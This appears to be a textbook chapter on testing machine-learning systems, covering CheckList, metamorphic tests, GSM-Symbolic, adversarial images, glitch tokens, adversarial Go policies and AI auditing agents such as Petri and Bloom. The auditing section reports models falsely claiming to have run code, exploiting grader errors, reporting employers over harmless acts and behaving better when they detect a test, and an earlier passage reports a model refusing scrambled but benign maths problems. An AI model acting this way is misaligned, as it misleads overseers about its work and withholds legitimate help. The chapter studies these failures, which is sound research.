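Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed ideas from software testing for CheckList, a method and tool for testing language systems. The tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and tries to write three types of test for each. The failure rates in this table are for Google's commercial sentiment service, which rated text as positive, negative or neutral:

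| Type | What the tester does | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple inputs with known answers | "I didn't love the food" should be negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer | Replacing a place name in a tweet | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should move the answer one way, if at all | Adding "You are lame." shouldn't make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

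Templates make such tests easy to write in large numbers. "I didn't love the food" has slots for a negation, a positive verb and a noun, and ten options for each slot give 1,000 sentences.

The tests revealed large differences that ordinary scores did not show. BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard sentiment test. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. Services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon each failed at least 90% of the time. In one trial, the team responsible for a commercial sentiment model found new bugs in it, although they had already tested it extensively.

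A minimum functionality test shows that a system lacks a basic ability or applies it unreliably. The failure rate doesn't show how often customers will run into the problem, because they don't write from templates. People choose which abilities to test, so a fault nobody has thought of can remain hidden. The systems in these tests date from 2019, but the approach is still in use. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), for example, adapted CheckList's typing errors and word substitutions to large language models.

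### Testing without an answer key

The invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing, which programmers use when they can't easily check a program's answers. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but does know that sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*). If a program's values for the two sides differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong.

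Ribeiro and colleagues used this method on models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Swapping the order of the questions should make no difference, but it changed BERT's answer in 4.4% of cases and RoBERTa's in 2.2%. If question A means the same as B and the same as C, then B and C should match. BERT broke this rule in 9.7% of cases and RoBERTa in 8.5%. The checks need no labeled questions, so a tester can run them on as much real text as is available.

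These tests miss consistent errors. For example, a spam filter that never marks anything as spam passes every invariance test. The tester also can't tell from a failure which of the two answers is wrong, and the failure counts only if the relation should hold for that input.

### One word problem, five variants

Testers can also alter a familiar task. In base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8, 36 + 47 is 84. The sum of 6 and 7 is one nine and four, so the 1 carries, and 3 + 4 + 1 is 8. A model that answers 83 has probably used ordinary base 10. It may instead have misunderstood the instruction, so the tester should first ask it to count in base 9. *A2RBench* (2026) similarly changed the symbols in automatically generated reasoning puzzles. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 17.7 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 4.6, although the two had nearly the same overall score.

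A school maths problem can be altered in more ways:

*Maya's only pencils are in 3 boxes of 12. She gives Tom 10 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?*

The answer is 36 − 10 = 26. Here are five variants, each with a wrong answer that would be informative:

| Variant | Change | Right answer | Informative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Maya, Tom and the pencils become Ines, Kofi and chisels | 26 | anything else |
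| New numbers | 7 boxes of 46, and she gives away 85 | 237 | 26 |
| Irrelevant fact | "Five of the pencils are shorter than the rest." | 26 | 21 |
| Reversed condition | Tom gives Maya 10 pencils | 46 | 26 |
| Impossible condition | Maya gives Tom 40 pencils | this can't happen | −4 |

A model that fails only when the names change probably depends on familiar wording. With new numbers, an answer of 26 suggests it has memorised the original, while 227 looks like an arithmetic error. The tester can check by asking for 7 × 46 − 85 without the story. If the model still fails, understanding the story isn't the problem.

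An answer of 21 suggests a heuristic that uses every number in the question, and an answer of 26 to the reversed version suggests that the word "gives" triggers a subtraction. If the model answers −4 to the version with the impossible condition, its arithmetic is correct, but it hasn't checked whether the result makes sense. It may also give a number because exam questions normally have an answer, so a fair test would state that some questions don't. If the model also fails the original problem, the variants reveal little, because the whole task may be too hard for it.

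A model can get any question wrong by chance, so a tester needs many problems, each in all six versions, and should compare how often the model fails each version. A metamorphic relation can add cases without an answer key. For example, doubling both the number of boxes and the number of pencils Maya gives away should double the answer, from 26 to 52.

### GSM-Symbolic and the kiwis

In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, into templates. They generated 50 versions of each question with new names and numbers, and tested 25 language models on them. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was at the high end of the range of scores on the altered sets, which could mean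 that some of the originals had been in their training data. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, scored only negligibly lower on the altered questions.

Irrelevant facts lowered accuracy much more, by over 65% for one model. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models copy steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

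Later work has weakened both parts of this case. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a small difference between its scores on two sets of questions may be chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) used GSM-Symbolic as its example in a call for basic statistics. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and found a statistically significant change in only eight.

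They also found that the altered questions tended to contain larger numbers, although Apple's researchers had tried to keep the ranges similar. To measure this, they added the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. The pencil problem scores log 3 + log 12 + log 10, or about 2.6, and the version with new numbers scores 4.4. After they allowed for this difference, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For those models, the evidence of difficulty with larger numbers is at least as strong as the evidence of memorised questions.

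*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with irrelevant facts. Apple hadn't released those questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting statements. On the full set, the models' accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. But many of the statements weren't clearly irrelevant. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 statements as truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and even GPT-4o, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

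Leading models therefore no longer have this weakness, at least when the extra fact is plainly irrelevant. The weakness may also have been smaller in 2024 than it looked, since GPT-4o was one of the original models. But a model filtered the statements used in the check and may have removed the ones that confuse models. Ambiguity doesn't justify the kiwi answer, because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

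### Small edits that require a new method

When only names and numbers change, the original method still works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the original method fails. Twelve PhD students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from US school competitions. For each problem they wrote a simple version, which the original method can solve, and a hard version, which looks almost the same but needs a different method.

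One original problem seats ten people at a round table, chooses three at random, and asks for the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 sit together, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The second speaker can be any of the ten people, with the two neighbours in either order, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of its wrong answers, it applied the original condition and got 1/12.

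| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Scores fall partly because the hard versions are harder to solve. To separate the effect of added difficulty from that of misapplied methods, Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's wrong solutions. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised techniques or assumptions that no longer fit. These estimates are rough because the samples are small, but reading the solutions provides much better evidence than the scores alone.

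The original problems have since become too easy to be useful for comparing leading models. Vals AI stopped testing new models on its leaderboard for 500 MATH problems, *MATH 500* (2026), after the top score reached 96.4%. Newer tests alter harder problems. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues took problems from AIME, a US competition, and disguised the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the words or wrote the text in a zigzag. In nearly every case, they told the model how to decode the text.

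GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer, perhaps because its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attack. Gemini's losses depended heavily on how the text was scrambled. It scored 99% on the AIME 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, and 65% when it ran up and down columns. The models may have failed more at recovering the text than at the mathematics.

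Other results from 2026 are uneven:

- *Fragile Thoughts* planted errors in partly worked solutions. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two Claude 4.5 models scored about as well as before, and Gemini 3 Flash was able to find and correct the mistake.
- *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* asked models to predict the output of short programs. When the inputs changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to about 80%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. But when a changed input made the program crash, Gemini predicted an error only about half the time. This resembles the impossible pencils, since the model has to notice that there is no ordinary answer.
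- *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* added typing errors. The "thinking" mode of GPT-5.4 lost almost 15 points on average from simulated keyboard slips, and school maths suffered most.

The last result seems to conflict with GPT-5.4's 3% loss on the disguised AIME problems. One possible reason is that a reader can undo the disguises exactly, whereas a typing error may destroy information, such as a digit. The best models of early 2026 coped well with most changes that would have caused trouble in 2024, but each still had particular weaknesses. Their developers have since released stronger models.

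### A small change to an artificial language

Researchers can design more exact tests when they also control the training data. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni described a small transformer they had trained on many tiny artificial languages. For each language, the network received a few nonsense phrases, each paired with a row of coloured discs that gave its meaning, and had to translate a new phrase. The words' meanings changed between languages, so memorising them did not help.

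The network did very well, and Lake and Baroni presented the result as an answer to a challenge from 1988. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had pointed out that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and argued that nothing about neural networks guarantees this.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, re-tested the best of the original networks in June 2026. The main test language has three rules, shown here with English words in place of the nonsense ones:

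| Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| red thrice | red red red |
| red after blue | blue red |
| red surround blue | red blue red |

"Red surround blue after blue thrice" therefore means blue blue blue, then red blue red. The network had seen the word for blue only on its own. Goodale and Mascarenhas tried this phrase with every assignment of words to colours, and the network got it right in 46% of them. In another 24%, its answer fitted a different way of grouping the words. The choice of colour shouldn't matter, but the network was right 62% of the time when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

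Lake and Baroni had tested a very similar phrase, "blue surround blue after blue thrice", and the network had passed. But the right answer is six blue discs, so a network that put the parts in the wrong order would also pass. Changing one colour in the phrase made the order of the parts visible in the answer.

The network also failed on rules that repeat a word once or nine times, because every rule it was trained on produced between two and eight discs. It couldn't even copy such an example when the answer was in the prompt. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn those either.

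Lake and Baroni don't appear to have published a reply. Lake did suggest privately that the order of the examples might have lowered the score on the red and blue phrase. Shuffling them raised it from 46% to 64%, though the order shouldn't matter either. Lake and Baroni had also written in the original article that the method should work only when a new language resembles those in training. That caveat applies to the rules that repeat a word once or nine times, but not to a phrase built from familiar rules.

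In November, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues reported a clearer failure of the same kind in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026). Their copy of the network scored 95.2% on the standard test. They gave it examples of a rule that reverses the order of two parts and a rule that keeps it, then asked about phrases that used the reversing rule, the order-keeping rule and the reversing rule again. The network got none of these phrases right, although it answered both halves of the problem correctly 98.8% of the time when asked them separately. One of Lake and Baroni's own networks failed in the same way.

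These results undermine the claim that the network had mastered the rules. Neither team tested the new phrases on people, so the results don't show that people would do better, although Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect they would. The results also don't show much about large language models, which learn from far more varied data.

### Is the input new to the model?

Lake and Baroni's critics knew what the network had trained on. Outsiders usually don't know this for a model trained on much of the internet, and its training data may have included the test questions or close copies of them. Researchers call this overlap contamination. It matters most when a model passes, since the model may have memorized the answer. A wrong answer still counts as an error even if the question was in the training data.

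People who have the training data can search it for long runs of words from each test question. This finds exact copies but misses translations and rewordings. Outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in the scores, and MATH-Perturb found a clear one. MetaMath-13B, an open maths model, solved 32% of the original problems from the training part of the MATH collection but only 5% of those from the test part. After simple changes to the problems, it solved about 7% and 8% respectively, so the gap had depended on the exact problems.

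o1-mini scored almost the same on the two parts, 94% and 95%. This suggests that it had no particular advantage on the training part, but both parts have been online for years, so a model could have seen them equally often.

Freshly written questions avoid the problem for a while. A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its data, although an older question with the same idea might have been. Writing good questions is expensive, and new ones may be harder than the old ones, in which case a lower score could simply reflect the added difficulty. Once the questions are published, they can also be used to train the next model. GSM1K, a set of new questions in the style of GSM8K, was kept private, according to Mirzadeh and colleagues. But other researchers can't check private questions, and anyone who tests a commercial model through its developer's service has to send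 the questions to the developer.

A program can generate enough new questions for a tester to use fresh ones every time. But it may also introduce unintended differences, such as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. Developers can also train a model on questions from the same program, so that the test questions follow a familiar pattern even though their wording is new.

The artificial languages show that a new question may differ little from the training data. Willkomm and colleagues examined the 200 languages in the standard test, none of which was an exact repeat from training. In 178 of them, the three rules had forms that had already occurred together in training. Another 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and only one contained a form of rule that was absent from training.

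## How are failing inputs found that nobody thought of?

A hand-designed test can expose a fault only if somebody has thought of that kind of fault. A program can search more widely by changing an input slightly, keeping the change if the system seems closer to failing, and repeating this thousands of times. The program needs a score for how close each input comes to causing a failure, and much of the research has been about choosing that score.

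### Counting neurons instead of lines

Programmers who test ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. Networks need a different measure because they run the same lines for almost any input, as microgpt does.

In 2017 Pei and colleagues introduced *DeepXplore*, a testing tool that they tried on 15 networks for tasks such as steering cars, recognising images and detecting malicious software. For most of these networks, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. The team therefore proposed measuring neuron coverage:

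coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds *t* for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

If a photograph of a red car activates five neurons out of eight, the coverage is 62.5%. If a photograph of a face then activates two of the other three, coverage rises to 87.5%. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold *t*, which the tester chooses. With *t* at 0.75, ten random inputs never covered more than 34% of any network's neurons. Even all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84%, depending on the network.

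### Searching for a disagreement

A search that produces thousands of new inputs also needs a way to recognise wrong answers without asking a person to label each one. DeepXplore compares several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an input that they all put in the same class *c*, picks one network *j*, and changes the input to raise this score:

(sum of P*ₖ*(*c*) over the other networks) − *λ*₁ · P*ⱼ*(*c*) + *λ*₂ · *a*

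*Pₖ*(*c*) is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c*, and *a* is the activation of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The two *λ*'s set how much each term counts toward the score. The program calculates how the score would change if each part of the input changed a little, then changes the input in the direction that raises the score. Training does something similar but keeps the inputs fixed and changes the network's weights.

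Suppose two networks give a picture "car" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93. With *λ*₁ at 1 and the neuron term left out, the score is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.30 after some steps, the score is 0.60, and the second network probably calls the picture something else.

Without limits, such a search might produce meaningless pictures, so the user restricts the changes it can make. For photographs, the team allowed changes in lighting, or small black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android malware, they let the program add entries to a file that describes the app but not remove any, so that the app would still work. The search found thousands of disagreements, at about a second each on an ordinary laptop. In one of them, a driving network correctly steered left when shown a photograph of a road, but steered right, into the guard rail, when the photograph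 was slightly darker.

When only one answer can be right, a disagreement between networks proves that at least one of them is wrong. But networks with the same fault give the same wrong answer, so comparing them would miss the fault. For example, McCoy and colleagues trained a hundred copies of BERT, and nearly all of them failed on passive sentences, so comparing them would have revealed little about that failure.

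### Does activating more neurons find more faults?

The disagreement part of DeepXplore's score has fared better than the coverage part. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, took two standard methods of searching for failures and added a term that rewarded them for activating more neurons. They generated 2,095 sets of test inputs for eight networks and compared each set's coverage with three qualities that a tester would want. They had 64 results for each:

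| Quality of the test inputs | Rises strongly with coverage | Falls as coverage rises |
|---|---|---|
| They make the network fail | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| They look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| They lead to a variety of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal of a search.

An example from the original DeepXplore work suggests one reason for the poor results. A network might mistake a clown for a car because its neurons for "nose" and "red" are both strongly active, which is rare in ordinary photographs. But an ordinary face activates the first neuron and a red car activates the second, so both would count as covered before anyone had tried a clown. Eight neurons have 256 combinations of on and off, but neuron coverage records only whether each of the eight has been on.

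*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the part of the search that deliberately looks for errors. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated and extended earlier experiments on nine models. Searches guided by the loss found more failures than searches guided by coverage, and retraining a model on inputs that had raised coverage helped it no more than retraining it on inputs that hadn't. But retraining on the failures from one kind of search did not repair those from the other. The two kinds therefore find different faults, and a tester with enough time has some reason to run both.

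Researchers have proposed many replacements for simple neuron coverage, but these have problems too. One of them, NLC (2023), measures how widely activations vary instead of whether they pass a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues point out in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (2026) that adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the set. NLC's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.42%.

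### A small change to every pixel

An adversarial input is one found by searching for a failure. The best-known kind is an altered photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that a network misclassifies. A tester who already knows the right answer for an input can use the loss as the score in this search.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step is often enough:

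*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

Here *x* is the list of pixel values and *L* is the loss for the correct answer. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The method uses only the sign of this effect, not its size, so it moves every pixel by the same small amount *ε* in whichever direction raises the loss.

A classifier with no hidden layers shows why this works. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive. Suppose also that a photograph of a cat has a total of 0.5. We darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1, and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.00007, but together they lower it by 0.7. The total is now −0.2, so the classifier no longer outputs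 "cat".

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.007, a hundred times less than the calculated step does. A tester could therefore add random noise to the photograph for a very long time without finding the failure that the one calculated step produces.

Networks have many layers, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like this simple classifier for the same step to work. The network they tested misclassified about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits. They then altered the digits with *ε* at 0.25, which is a visible change but leaves them readable to people. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. Other networks also misclassified many of the altered images, so an attacker may not need the weights of the network under attack.

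Training on altered images as well as ordinary ones reduced the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. The network trained on altered images was still very confident when it was wrong, and this test used only the method of attack it had trained against.

Text is harder to search this way because a word can't be changed by 0.7%. A program has to replace whole words or sentences, which may change the meaning. Failures from rewording can also depend on details that the tester didn't mean to test. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 399 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly and gave the model six existing rewordings of each. It got 193 of the 2,394 versions wrong, or 8%. In another experiment, they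 listed the answer options in four different orders. Of 32 rewordings that caused an error in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did in all four. So a rewording found by a search may cause an error only when the answer options are in a particular order.

### Words that a model has hardly seen

Researchers can find some failing inputs by inspecting a model's weights. A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build with a separate program and a separate, smaller collection of text. A string that is common in that collection can get its own token but hardly occur in the model's training data. The model has a row of weights for every token, and training barely adjusts the row for a token this rare. A well-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp". When a prompt contains such a token, the model may produce nonsense, repeat itself, or misidentify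 the token as another word.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these tokens without guessing. In many models, weight decay shrinks every row slightly at each training step, while the rows of tokens that occur in the training text also receive useful adjustments. If each step shrinks a row by one part in 100,000, the row of a token that never occurred has less than 1% of its original size after 500,000 steps. Their method therefore sorts the tokens by row size and picks out those with the smallest rows.

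Some models use the same table for reading tokens and for predicting them, so this method doesn't work. Training pushes down the predictions for all tokens that never occur, and their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference row *u*, and calculate each row *r*'s distance from it:

distance = 1 − (*r* · *u*) / (|*r*| |*u*|)

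The distance is 0 if the two rows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

A suspicious row isn't proof of a fault, so the second stage runs the model. The program takes the most suspicious 2% of tokens and asks the model to repeat each one, in prompts that make this very easy with normal tokens. It counts a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of even 1%. These are some of the results:

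| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |

Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo, an open model, to check how many faulty tokens the first stage misses. They confirmed 191, compared with 175 when they tested only the 993 most suspicious. Testing about 2% of the tokens therefore found about 92% of the faulty ones. OLMo's training data is public, and the suspicious rows did belong to tokens that rarely or never occur in it.

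The results also suggest that such tokens can arise when a model's vocabulary comes from different text than its training data. GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary comes from its own training text, has very few of them, while GPT-J, which uses an older model's vocabulary, has many. In StarCoder2, a model for programming, a single file of Wordle solutions put several words for Swiss German dialects into the vocabulary.

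Outsiders can't inspect the rows of a commercial model, but they can try tokens that failed in open models with the same vocabulary. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. Even with open models, the method's strict threshold misses tokens that cause trouble only sometimes. Land and Bartolo also studied only one common way of building a vocabulary, and the models in the table are from 2024 or earlier. Still, the approach shows that people can learn something useful from a model's weights without understanding its learned algorithm, if they ask a narrow enough question.

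### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

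In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned from its own moves, not KataGo's, so its training didn't push it to become good at Go in general. When planning, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it couldn't see the weights. It began against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

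The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The team then blocked KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

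Training a new attacker against this protected version produced a very different strategy. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't detect the danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

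This cyclic attack beat the unprotected KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move. Much deeper search helped only somewhat. At ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs can easily beat the attacker, which wins by exploiting a particular gap in KataGo's play. Training had not exposed this gap because KataGo's only opponent in training had it too.

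People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot an enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start. Others have since used cyclic attacks against several Go programs. This is good evidence that the programs generally misjudge rings, because moves that exploited a numerical accident in one network would be unlikely to work against the others.

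KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. After further training against that version, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, with more of the same training. For the second, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The third replaced the type of network, in case the fault came from the way KataGo's network processes small areas of the board. They trained new attackers against each:

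| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Visits by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| The same | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| The same | Cyclic, from the last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
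| Transformer network | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. All the other attacks use rings, and people find the variants about equally easy to defend against. KataGo's networks seem to have learned about the rings that appeared in their training without learning the general idea.

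The defences gave some protection. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and the win rate of the cyclic attack on the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary of the work. Defending against an attack that doesn't change also took relatively little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them, so faster searches for attacks might make this defence practical. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer cautioned against reading much into which variant an attacker happens to find, because there are so many possible ring fights.

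*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns networks that work out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer so that the computer can correct them. A trained attacker fooled one such network in 91.2% of attempts. Retraining the network on the failures cut this to 16.2% but lowered its ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. A new attacker then found a weak spot that the first had not exploited, which accounted for most of its successes.

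### Agents that interview a model

A Go program either wins or loses, but deciding whether a chatbot has flattered a user or hidden a mistake takes judgement, and a person can read only so many conversations. Since 2025, several groups have used language models both to search for failures and to judge them. An auditing agent is an AI system that probes another model, the target, for faults.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trained "investigator agents" in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025). Each agent receives a description or an example of a behaviour and writes a prompt to produce it. It first learns to guess the question from the answer in ordinary conversations. Then it practises on the model being tested, and training favours prompts that make the behaviour more likely. When the goal was to elicit false statements, its prompts succeeded 85% of the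 time. Unlike the altered pixels, these prompts are readable sentences, so a person can often see what set off the failure. Transluce also used investigator agents on an early version of OpenAI's o3 and found that the model often claimed to have run code when it had no way to do so.

Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, needs no special training. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model hides its own mistakes at work". The auditor, a language model, invents a company and a job for the target, plays the user, and makes up the results when the target tries to use a tool. If the target deletes the wrong file and immediately admits it, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation, add a deadline or an angry manager, and try again. A judge, also a language model, then scores the conversation on qualities such as honesty. The researcher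 reads the worst cases and rewrites the instruction.

The first trial, which used 111 instructions on 14 models, revealed a fault that few people would have thought to test for. Some models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was plainly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea. They seem to have reacted more to the style of the story than to its events.

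Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. It takes a description of the behaviour, determines what would count as an example, generates many different scenarios, runs them and scores the results. It is better suited than Petri to comparing models, but Petri is more useful for finding out what to measure.

Researchers test how much such agents miss by planting faults in a model and checking whether the agent finds them. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports results for three early agents. One held hundreds of conversations with each target and found seven of ten planted behaviours. Another wrote tests for behaviours it was told about, and 88% of its tests distinguished the altered model from an ordinary one. The hardest task was to discover, without any hint, that a model had been trained to exploit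 errors in the systems that grade its answers. A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time, even with a tool for examining the model's activations. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

Bloom scored the altered model higher than the ordinary one for nine of ten planted behaviours. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much, so Bloom's failure to separate the two models was mostly due to a badly chosen comparison.

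The judge also makes mistakes. Anthropic compared Bloom's scores with people's scores for 40 conversations. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 0.75. Agreement this close is enough to choose which conversations a person should read first, but false alarms can still outnumber real faults when the faults are rare. Suppose a target misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 conversations, and a judge catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 109 conversations, about 100 of them harmless.

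If the auditor's invented company is implausible or the tools return strange results, the target may detect the test and behave better than it otherwise would. Petri 2.0, which Anthropic released in January 2026, added a check on how realistic the auditor's messages are, along with 70 new instructions.

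## How do you get from a failure to its cause?

A failing input shows that a network has a fault, but several faults could have produced the same wrong answer. Testers narrow them down in much the same way whether the subject is a spam filter, a self-driving car or an animal, and one of the best examples is more than a century old.

### From a misfiled message to a repair

Suppose the trained spam filter puts a dentist's message in the junk folder. The message offers a free slot on Thursday and includes a link to confirm it. The tester first reruns the filter on the same message to check that the failure repeats. The filter gives the same answer every time, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a tester has to run them repeatedly and count the failures. If a chatbot fails on 30% of tries, one success after a change to the prompt is weak evidence that the change helped,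 because the chatbot had a 70% chance of succeeding without it.

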